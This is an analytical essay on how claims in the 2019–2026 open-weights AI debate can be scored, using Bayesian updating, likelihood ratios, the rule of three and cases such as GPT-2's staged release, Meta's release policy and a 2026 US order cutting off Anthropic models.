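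The computer scientist and entrepreneur Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argued that concern about safety was letting a few private companies control who does the most advanced AI research. He proposed a research commons with enough resources to compete, but did not want "openness at all costs". Alexander wrote that only an open model can truly belong to its user, and that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people are independent or "corporate serfs".

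The prediction that restricting open weights would concentrate power cannot be tested yet because the US has not restricted them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration's August framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review, and that the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. If the industry becomes more concentrated under those rules, the change can't be attributed to restrictions on open weights.

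The other half of the argument, that open weights keep power dispersed, can be tested now. Amodei doubts it, arguing in his August post that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules, and that open weights "simply shift the concentration somewhat" towards whoever owns the most computing power. Suppose a forecaster expects the three largest AI developers to take 90% of the industry's revenue in 2030 if governments restrict weights, and 60% if they do not. If weights stay open and the share reaches 85%, the 60% forecast was far too low, and the 90% forecast cannot be scored because its condition was never met. Open weights would have failed to prevent concentration, but restricting them might still have made it worse.

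Revenue growth alone would not settle this. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, cites a report that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The company grew that fast while its customers could have downloaded free models, but its market share could still have fallen if competitors grew faster.

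Some people expect openness to concentrate power. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, argued that open weights discourage companies from investing in new models. According to ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre that disputes the argument, Ball thinks a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. OpenAI signed the July letter, which predicts nearly the reverse.

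The effect of a restriction would also depend on its design. Amodei conceded that banning Chinese open models from US businesses "would protect US AI companies from competition", so both sides expect that measure to reduce competition. They disagree about testing. The investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a testing agency would create long queues and put the US at a disadvantage to China. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison is weak because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading AI model. Mishcon de Reya made the more relevant point that a rich company can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small open-source team. Exempting small developers would reduce that problem but leave their models untested.

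### The June 2026 order as a partial test

A few weeks before the letter, a US government order briefly showed how customers can lose access to closed AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order applied inside the US as well as abroad, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

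The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

The restrictions ended in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and then restored global access to Fable 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners.

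The order did not meet the condition of the prediction about concentrated power, because it restricted closed models and left open weights alone. It also ended too soon to change the structure of the industry. But it supports one step in the argument, because a single government decision took a model away from all its users at once. That could not have happened to people running a downloaded copy. For several days, only people in a group approved by the US government could use Mythos 5, which is the kind of state control that supporters of open weights warn about.

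*Dependence Day?* (2026), from the French AI and Digital Council, treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal. Kahn cites a report that the UK government began assessing how losing access to leading American models would harm the country. The security executive Alex Stamos, quoted in Tom's Hardware, said that companies were rushing to arrange backup contracts for open-weight models from outside the US.

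Those customers were spreading their business among more suppliers, which reduces concentration. They could do so because open models were available, and a restriction that also covered open models would have left them with fewer alternatives. The order therefore supports the claim that closed models make their users dependent, but it does not show how much power a restriction on open weights would concentrate, or for how long.

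### "An unwinnable battle"

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published two weeks after the order, the security writer Uren (2026) argued that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors was "an unwinnable battle". He wanted governments to spend less effort on safeguards and export bans and more on securing computer systems. An essay in Just Security argues that if the US stopped American developers from releasing open weights, it probably could not slow China's progress, and much of the world would build on Chinese models instead.

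This argument that restrictions are futile is hard to reconcile with the warning about concentrated power. If others release equally good weights anyway, a restriction cannot leave a few companies in control. Both claims can be true only if they describe different groups. For example, a US ban might stop law-abiding American businesses from using open models while criminals kept downloading them. Someone who makes both predictions should say who would lose access and who would keep it.

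The record so far mostly supports the claim that others will release. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Webster (2026) notes that observers have speculated since January 2025 that China's government would eventually force its developers to keep models closed, yet Chinese companies have continued to release weights. Those forecasts had no deadline, so they are not yet wrong, but the past 18 months count against them.

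Withholding a model can be valuable even if others will eventually release an equivalent one. Suppose an open model would cause $1 billion of damage a month, and withholding it delays an equivalent release by five months. Total damage by any date after that release would be $5 billion lower, even if the monthly damage after release is the same. It would be lower still if defenders used the time to look for flaws, as they did in Project Glasswing. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how this reduction in damage compares with the benefits people lose during those five months. Mishcon de Reya's lawyers accept that closed weights "may buy time" but think they do not materially change the long-term outcome.

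Developers do sometimes withhold weights. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, a more capable model that it kept closed, and that Meta cited safety concerns as a reason to withhold its most capable models. But restraint by American companies does little to refute the futility argument while Chinese companies release strong models.

China's policy would be a better test. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry was considering controls on both closed and open models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected a system in which developers could release basic models freely, would need a security review for leading ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The Next Web's *China weighs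 curbing overseas access to its top AI models* says this would reduce the supply of cheap open models that European developers rely on. If Beijing enforced such a system, the futility argument would lose its main example.

The prediction that "others will release it anyway" also needs a deadline. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by months. If closed models gained a dangerous ability and nobody published weights with that ability within two years, the prediction would have failed for that ability. A leak would count as a security failure and would support the broader claim that attackers eventually get the models.

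Even then, people would have to find out why nobody had released such a model. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power has left China about two years behind the US. If Chinese developers published nothing comparable because they could not build it, that would be evidence that chip controls work, but it would reveal little about whether rules against releasing weights work.

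## How both sides changed their claims, 2019 to 2026

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts of political and economic events. He also studied how the experts reacted when they were wrong, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins, a typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, and each expert divided ten points among the three outcomes. Most experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

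Tetlock also checked whether experts changed their minds as much as they should have. As CXO Advisory explains in a summary of the book, his benchmark was Bayes' rule, which determines how far a belief should move when evidence arrives:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

Suppose a forecaster in early 2025 was 70% sure that AI models greatly help novices in the laboratory. The forecaster thought a trial would have a 20% chance of finding no clear benefit if this was true, and an 80% chance if it was false. The Active Site trial then found no clear benefit. By the forecaster's estimates, that result was a quarter as likely if the belief was true as if it was false, so the odds should fall from 70 to 30, or 2.33, to 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. A forecaster with these estimates who moved only to 65%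 would be ignoring most of the evidence.

### Defending a failed forecast

Experts whose forecasts failed often changed their beliefs less than Bayes' rule required and defended their original reasoning instead. Tetlock catalogued these defences, and most have a counterpart in the open-weights debate.

Defenders of a forecast that has not come true can say it was right but early. OpenAI held back its largest GPT-2 model in February 2019, partly for fear of fake news, and nine months later reported no strong evidence of misuse. A defender could say that the fear was only premature, since later models write much better. That may be true, but the forecast had no deadline, so nobody could ever show this defense to be false.

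Another argument is that the predicted event almost happened. In the 2023 MIT experiment on pandemic agents, no participant collected all the necessary information, but one came very close. A supporter of the warning could reasonably count that as partial support if they would also have counted a narrow success as partial evidence against it.

Forecasters may also say that their conditions were not met. Attackers could download GLM-5.3 only after defenders had spent almost five months using Claude Mythos Preview to fix flaws, so a supporter of the April 2026 warnings could say the warnings were about a less prepared world. This argument is stronger when the forecaster stated the condition beforehand, as Dario Amodei did in 2023 when he limited his warning about biology to a world without appropriate guardrails.

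Chance is also sometimes a reasonable explanation for a failed prediction. Most forecasters expected AI models to help novices more than they did in the Active Site trial, but so few participants finished that chance could easily have hidden a real benefit.

Tetlock also met experts who admitted a mistake but said it was the right one to make. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, similarly defended the company's caution over GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. On this view, the caution was useful even if GPT-2 was harmless. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

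Any of these defences can be correct, but they become suspicious when someone uses them only for their own failed predictions. A person who says after a quiet year that a disaster nearly happened should be equally willing to say, after a disaster, that it was nearly avoided.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 could write realistic paragraphs, and Synced (2019) reports that fears about fake news led OpenAI to take the unusual step of withholding parts of its work. The company released a version with 124 million parameters in February 2019, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

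In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model within a few months, but that a research partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. Stating these conditions in advance was good practice, though OpenAI did not say how much misuse would be enough to change the plan.

The evidence was mixed. By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had written in August that a working detector would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 machine-written articles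 and 495 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human-written.

OpenAI also changed how it interpreted evidence that readers found GPT-2's writing credible. In August, it cited research by its partners at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. It wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November, OpenAI was "more inclined to release" the full model because its credibility score in a Cornell survey, 6.91 out of 10, was only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version.

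In August OpenAI compared GPT-2 with human journalism, and in November it compared the new version with the one it had published three months earlier. The new version scored 0.19 points higher than that model, but 0.84 points higher than the 355-million-parameter version, which had scored 6.07. The November comparison is an early example of a relative threshold. OpenAI used a similar comparison for gpt-oss in 2025, and *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) criticised it as "a moving target".

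Replication was a better reason to publish. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so withholding it kept it from fewer and fewer people. However, none of them had yet released a full-size model, which OpenAI took as a sign that developers could coordinate.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, as people who call it a false alarm correctly say, but it had kept the full model private for nine months, so its observations were mainly about the smaller versions. When it decided to release the full model, it didn't withdraw its general worry about later ones. It wrote in August that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time", and in November that misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent.

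### Zuckerberg on openness

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an open letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open-source AI would be safer than the alternatives and good for Meta's business.

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published another letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, and that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was "now in sight". He said it would raise "novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He didn't mention his 2024 letter. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) described the new wording as a shift that might mean Meta was preparing to release less.

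When an analyst asked on an investor call that day how his thinking about open source had changed, Zuckerberg said he did not think it had "particularly changed" (transcript, Meta 2025). He expected Meta to keep sharing leading open models, but not to release everything. He also gave a commercial reason for holding some back: a few models were becoming so large that hardly anyone else could use them, and releasing those might mainly help competitors.

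An earlier interview supports him. In April 2024, three months before his first letter, Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had not committed to releasing "every single thing that we do". He said Meta would not release a model if there was "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what kind of change he meant, Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract and depended on which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. Patel pointed out that anyone could fine-tune the mitigations out of an open model, and Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue.

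His caution in 2025 was therefore not new, although he emphasised it much more. But he had never described the qualitative change, so Meta could have released or withheld almost any model without contradicting him. The framework Meta published in February 2025 was more specific but left much to the company's judgement.

The emphasis changed again in 2026. Meta had at first kept its Muse Spark model closed, and *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) described the company as having "pivoted" over the previous year or so. In August, Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and criticised the idea that extreme concentration of power was the only safe path. On the same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model small enough for a personal computer (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source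 approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026).

In October, Meta published the weights of a much larger model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the release thresholds in the company's own framework, and that Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public. Zuckerberg's 2025 forecast that Meta would keep sharing leading open models has therefore held up, though the forecast had no deadline and Meta took more than 14 months to release a model this capable.

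### From fake news to viruses to cyberattacks

The harm that advocates of restriction discussed most also changed, from machine-written disinformation in 2019 to biological weapons by late 2023. In February 2026 a forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, still listed bioweapons among the catastrophic AI risks that were "arguably the most urgent". Two months later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and attention moved to cyberattacks.

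The record doesn't strongly support the view that the restriction side drops each fear when it fails to come true and picks another. In 2023, Seger and colleagues listed manipulation, biological weapons and cyberattacks together. Amodei warned the Senate about biology that year, and it was still his main example in July 2026, when most of the discussion was about hacking. Even Zuckerberg, who favoured open release, said in the April 2024 interview that it was "not that far-fetched" that a very intelligent AI could find security holes, as a hacker from a year or two in the future could.

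Attention mostly shifted as models gained new abilities. GPT-2 could write a passable news story, Llama 2 without its safeguards could discuss how to obtain a virus, and Mythos Preview could write exploits. It is reasonable to worry more about an ability once a model has it, but people should still check whether earlier fears came true. If OpenAI had predicted in 2019 that language models would write a tenth of all false news stories by 2023, researchers could have tried to test that prediction.

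### From little added risk to "an acceleration"

In 2024, supporters of open weights usually claimed that open models added little or no risk. By October 2026, Lambert was writing that a leak of Mythos Preview would have caused "a clear increase in cybersecurity incidents", though one "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

The two main 2024 documents, Kapoor and colleagues' paper and NTIA's report, assessed the models that existed at the time and did not predict that the risk would stay low. Both could therefore be right even if GLM-5.3 increased cyber risk two years later.

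Zuckerberg's reasoning in April 2024 came closer to a general prediction. He thought an attacker with a weaker AI would succeed less often against a system protected by a stronger one. When Patel asked whether biological weapons might be different, he conceded that he didn't know "that everything in the world is like that". His argument holds only if defenders have the stronger model and use it in time.

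The new wording is hard to test without numbers. Suppose there are 100 serious incidents a month, and the number normally grows by 3% a month. If the growth rate doubles to 6%, that is an acceleration, and there will be about 201 incidents a month after a year. If the number instead jumps to 200 in the first month and stays there, that is a step change. The monthly totals would be almost the same after a year, so only figures for the months in between could show which had happened. The step change would do more harm, because the higher rate would apply from the start.

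### One person or a whole side?

A side can appear to change its mind even if none of its members do. Suppose ten people write about open models and biological weapons in 2023. By 2026 all ten still hold the same view, but 30 newcomers are writing about cyberattacks. The share of writers who focus on biological weapons has fallen from 100% to 25%.

The same can happen within an organisation. RAND's 2024 and 2025 publications on biological risk suggest opposite conclusions, but different researchers wrote them using different methods. The change in RAND's published message is therefore not evidence that anyone there admitted a mistake.

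People worried about AI also disagree with each other about open models, so attributing their views to a single "safety side" can make a disagreement look like a contradiction. The forum post from February 2026 quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, who thought that in 2028 a minor lab might release an open model equal to the scenario's leading model of February 2027. He expected much more powerful closed systems to be in use by then, and to catch most terrorists who tried to use the open one. The post's author thought catching them would require worldwide surveillance that nobody could set up in time, but did not support regulating open-source AI yet.

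The table lists the main changes in order of the later claim's date. Where different people made the two claims, the row shows a change in the debate and should not count against any individual.

| Who and when | Earlier claim | Evidence in between | Later claim | Same speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February to November 2019 | Publishing the full GPT-2 risks misuse | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" | The full model can be public, but better ones will be likelier to attract misuse | Yes |
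| Restriction side, 2019 to 2023 | Language models could spread fake news | Llama 2 without safeguards discussed how to obtain a pandemic virus | Future open models could help people obtain biological weapons | No |
| Zuckerberg, July 2024 to July 2025 | Open source is safer than the alternatives | Early signs of AI systems improving themselves | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" | Yes |
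| RAND, 2024 to 2025 | Models do not measurably change the risk of a biological attack | Three models gave accurate instructions for recovering poliovirus | Models increase biological weapons risk | No |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters, before and after the Active Site results | 0.3% chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe in 2028 (median) | Novices with AI models were no likelier to finish the core tasks | 0.2% (median) | Yes |
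| Restriction side, February to April 2026 | Biological weapons are among the most urgent dangers | Mythos Preview built exploits without human help | Severe cyberattacks could follow if such models spread | No |
| Open-weights side, 2024 to October 2026 | Open models add little risk for now | GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits | A leaked Mythos Preview would mean "an acceleration", not a step change | No |
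| Meta, July 2025 to October 2026 | Some models may be too risky to release | Muse Spark Open met Meta's own thresholds | This model is safe enough to release | Yes |
| Lambert, 6 to 30 October 2026 | The world would have been "more or less fine" | The flaws and break-ins of "Black October" | "I'm not sure fine is the right word" | Yes |

### Telling an honest update from a moved goalpost

People who change a claim after new evidence may be learning from it, or they may be protecting themselves from having been wrong. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether they name the old claim, explain why they changed it, and accept some loss from doing so.

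The penalty for changing a claim might be a worse score, a point conceded to an opponent, or a new claim that is at least as easy to refute as the old one. Suppose someone predicts that an open model will raise the number of cyberattacks by less than 10%, and the model then raises it by 50%. If they now say they meant "less than 100%", they have made their claim harder to refute. If they admit the miss and predict a further rise of 10% to 20% next year, they risk being wrong again.

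| Speaker | Names the old claim? | Says what changed it? | Accepts a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, November 2019 | Partly | Yes | No |
| Co-author of the MIT paper, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zuckerberg, July 2025 | No | Partly | No |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lambert, 30 October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly |

OpenAI gave detailed evidence but presented the release as the last step of a plan that had gone well, without saying whether withholding the model had been necessary. When criticized, the MIT paper's co-author did better by openly conceding what the experiment could not show. One defender of the 2023 warnings did worse, redefining "serious" after someone produced a counterexample.

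Zuckerberg gets the lowest marks in the table partly because he denied having changed his position, but his April 2024 interview gives reasonable support for that denial. His letter can still be criticized for introducing a prominent warning without connecting it to the previous year's argument. He explained the commercial reasons only after an analyst asked.

Lambert reprinted the passage that people were attacking, named the events that had made him nervous about it, and gave credit to some of his opponents. But he still largely defended the passage. He began one explanation with "What my view was closer to", which recasts an old claim in a way that is easier to defend. Like the original, his revised position has no number or date, so it is no easier to refute.

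The forecasters pass most clearly, largely because Parry and colleagues' survey recorded their first estimates and required new ones after they had all seen the same results. Those who left their estimate unchanged could also be honest, since the trial was too small to rule out a large effect.

Passing this test doesn't make the new claim true, and someone who never changes position may have been right from the start. If people use the test mainly to embarrass those who fail part of it, they also give writers a reason to drop claims quietly instead of revisiting them. Lambert described the response to his 6 October post as a "barrage" that included "some hopeless dunk attempts". He returned to the subject anyway, though quietly dropping the claim would have been easier.

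## What the absence of harm so far does and does not show

Many people on the open-weights side said in 2023 and 2024 that open models were not yet dangerous, and no catastrophe has followed. They can fairly claim credit, but how much they deserve depends on whether anyone disagreed at the time and how likely it was that no catastrophe would follow even if they were wrong.

### Credit for saying "not yet"

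The absence of harm can favor one prediction over another only if the two disagreed about whether harm would occur. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little cyber risk, but Seger's and Gopal's teams had already granted that existing models arguably fell short of the dangerous threshold. Both sides expected a year with little harm, so such a year could not show which of them understood the danger better.

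Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance that current models will cause some defined harm within a year, and another gives 2%. The first therefore gives a 99% chance of no such harm, and the second gives 98%. If the harm does not occur, that result favors the first forecaster by only 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01 to 1. Against someone who gave a 40% chance of harm, the ratio would be 0.99 ÷ 0.60, or 1.65 to 1.

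A few people did say that models that already existed were dangerous. OpenAI worried in 2019 about misuse of GPT-2, and Brent and McKelvey wrote in 2025 that models from the previous year could already guide people towards biological weapons. Anyone who disagreed with them at the time has a better claim to credit than someone who disagreed only with Seger and colleagues.

"Not yet" also implies that the threat will come later, and someone who says it every year will be right until the year the threat arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of a disaster every year and another gives 10%. After nine years without a disaster, the first is ahead by (0.99 ÷ 0.90)⁹, or about 2.4 to 1, in the probability given to what actually happened. If the disaster happens in the tenth year, the second is ahead by about 4.2 to 1 over the whole decade, because that forecaster gave the disaster ten times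 the probability that the first did.

### What a quiet month is worth

Each of these comparisons is a likelihood ratio, the fraction used in Bayes' rule. It divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave to it.

For harms that could happen several times, a simple model is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ events a month, the chance of seeing none in T months is

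e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose one side expects a serious attack with an open model once a month, the other expects one every 24 months, and investigators publicly attribute every such attack to the model behind it.

| | Chance if one a month | Chance if one every 24 months | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet month | e^(−1) = 36.8% | e^(−1/24) = 95.9% | 2.6 to 1 |
| Three quiet months | e^(−3) = 5.0% | e^(−3/24) = 88.2% | About 18 to 1 |

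Someone who starts out thinking the two sides are equally likely to be right would give the more worried side a 28% chance of being right after one month without an attack, and a 5% chance after three. If at least one attack happened in the first month, they would give that side a 94% chance.

Investigators do not attribute every attack. If they attribute only 30%, the more worried side should expect 0.3 attributed attacks a month and the other side 0.0125. The chances of a month without one are 74.1% and 98.8%, and the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1. Ten months without an attributed attack would provide as much evidence as three would if every attack were attributed.

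Attacks may also cluster, for example when a criminal group reuses a successful method on several victims. If attacks came in groups of three, with the same average rates and full attribution, one quiet month would give a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1.

KIberblick, a German AI site, dates the publication of GLM-5.3's weights to 28 August 2026, 39 days before Lambert pointed to the lack of attributed attacks. With the rates in this example, 39 days without an attributed attack would favour the less worried side by 3.4 to 1 if investigators attributed every attack, and by 1.4 to 1 if they attributed 30% of them. Neither Lambert nor his opponents gave rates, so these ratios only illustrate how strong the evidence from that period could have been.

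### What a quiet year is worth for epidemics

For rare events, waiting is almost useless. Suppose two forecasters apply to every year the 0.3% and 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on large human-caused epidemics. The chances of a quiet year are 99.7% and 98.5%, so the ratio is

0.997 ÷ 0.985 = 1.012

or about 1.01 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast. Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by the same amount. The number of years needed to reach 10 to 1 is

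ln(10) ÷ ln(0.997 ÷ 0.985) = 2.303 ÷ 0.0121 ≈ 190

where ln is the natural logarithm. A year with such an epidemic would give 5 to 1 in favour of the higher forecast, which would cancel the evidence from about 133 quiet years.

The same method gives the waiting time for the other examples.

| Harm | Higher forecast | Lower forecast | Quiet time needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attacks, all attributed | One a month | One every 24 months | 2.4 months |
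| Serious attacks, 30% attributed | One a month | One every 24 months | 8 months |
| Large human-caused epidemic | 1.5% a year | 0.3% a year | 190 years |

People can therefore settle a dispute about frequent cyberattacks by waiting, provided they agree on what counts, but they cannot settle a dispute about epidemics that way. Several years without an AI-assisted epidemic are very weak evidence that the biological warnings were wrong, because such a period would be almost as likely if the warnings were right (a likelihood ratio very close to 1).

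### The rule of three

A likelihood ratio compares two forecasts. When one or both sides haven't given a number, people can still ask how high the risk could be without making the absence of harm so far surprising. Doctors face the same question when a new operation has caused no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons who claimed zero mortality that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

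The formula comes from finding the risk p at which n cases without an event would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 3%.

The same reasoning works for time. Three months with no attributed attack are compatible with a rate of up to one attack a month (3 ÷ 3) if investigators attribute every attack, and up to 3.3 a month if they attribute 30%. It would take 200 years without an epidemic to bring the upper limit on the yearly risk down to 1.5%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula only for more than 30 cases. For a shorter record, the exact calculation shows that three years without an epidemic are compatible with a yearly risk of up to 63%. Nobody in the debate believes the risk is that high, but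 their reasons don't come from the short record.

People can easily misuse the rule of three by treating its upper limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit may backfire when used in a later calculation, and advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative". Being candid means using everything already known about the risk. Suppose an analyst's knowledge of earlier attacks is worth about as much as having seen one attack in four months. After three more months without an attack, a reasonable estimate of the rate is one attack in seven months. The rule of three, applied to those three months alone, gives an upper limit of one attack a month, which is seven times as high.

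*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that such limits become even more pessimistic when people combine them. If none of ten kinds of attack has happened in 60 months, the limit for each kind is 0.05 a month, and adding them gives 0.5 a month. But because the record contains none of the ten kinds of attack, the limit for all ten together is also 0.05. Comparing limits between models can mislead too. A model released three months ago has a limit ten times that of a model released 30 months ago, even if both records are clean, because people have had less time to watch it.

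### Scoring rare disasters on earlier signs

Nobody can wait 190 years to score a forecast of a rare catastrophe, so such forecasts have to include predictions about things that happen sooner. Capability tests produce results fastest, and scoring predictions about them does not require finding a victim or identifying an attacker. A prediction that no open-weight model would complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attacks before 2027 would have been proved wrong by 29 October 2026, when AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported GLM-5.3's three successes.

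A claim about capability can also be correct when no harm has been observed. Fasano and colleagues concluded in September that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, while noting that defenders could use the same capabilities. The lack of attributed attacks by then does not contradict this conclusion, since malicious actors may have capabilities they have not used.

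Uplift trials are slower but closer to the harm, and they can separate forecasts sharply. In the Active Site trial, four of the 77 novices with AI models finished (about 5%), while the median prediction was 16% among superforecasters and 27% among all forecasters. Exactly four successes would be about 3,500 times as likely if the true rate were 16% as if it were 27%. Real forecasters are less certain than a single fixed rate implies, so the ratio between their forecasts would be smaller. Even so, the eight-week laboratory trial provided far more evidence about this part of the argument than a lifetime of waiting for an epidemic would.

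Attempts are also useful evidence because they usually outnumber successes. Suppose two forecasters agree that one in 50 attempted biological attacks would cause a large epidemic, but one puts the probability of such an epidemic at 1.5% a year and the other at 0.3%. They should then expect 0.75 and 0.15 attempts a year. If investigators detected every attempt, about four years without one would favor the lower forecast by 10 to 1, whereas counting only epidemics would take about 190 years to do the same. If investigators detected only 30% of attempts, it would take about 13 years. But if the forecasters agreed on the number of attempts and disagreed about how many would succeed, counting attempts would not help, and they would need a trial.

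Some signs appear before any attempt, which makes them weaker evidence. In June, Axios quoted a security consultant as saying that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Such discussion shows interest, which can come before use of the model, but forum members also discuss many tools that they never use in a serious attack.

All these signs leave out the last step from ability to catastrophe, which depends on motives, equipment and defences. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests addressing that step explicitly by having one team write detailed scenarios of disasters that have never happened. Insurance underwriters would then separately estimate the probability and cost of each. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asks them to estimate their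 losses from a car bomb that would spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

Carpenter and colleagues expect detailed scenarios to curb both pessimism and complacency, because implausible steps are harder to overlook when someone has to write them down. Estimates based on such scenarios would still be opinions about events nobody has seen, but each step would have its own number, so a later test or trial could show which number was wrong.

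### When a warning prevents the harm

If people acted on a warning and their action was effective, a quiet period afterward is much weaker evidence against the warning. Suppose companies respond to a warning with repairs that stop 80% of attacks. The side that expected one attack a month should now expect 0.2, and the side that expected one every 24 months should now expect one every 120. If every attack is attributed, a quiet month then favors the second side by 1.2 to 1 instead of 2.6 to 1. It is hard to find out whether the repairs stopped 80% of attacks, because people whose warnings seem to have failed have a strong incentive to say the repairs worked that well.

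The best-known dispute of this kind is about the Year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Many computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on the problem, and there were far fewer failures in January 2000 than people had feared. *y2k successful practice for ai alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the two explanations, which are that the investment prevented serious trouble or that there had been little danger to begin with. The economist John Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

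In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) argued that the repairs had mattered. His best evidence comes from people who tested systems by setting their clocks forward. When the operators of a Swedish nuclear plant did this in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. Visa found that 10% of its card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Some faults survived the repairs. A laboratory system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Some were told that they did not need further tests for Down's syndrome.

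These cases show that the bug was real and could do serious damage, but not that society was close to collapse. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. It found that 10% used dates and 4% of those, about three machines, had a fault.

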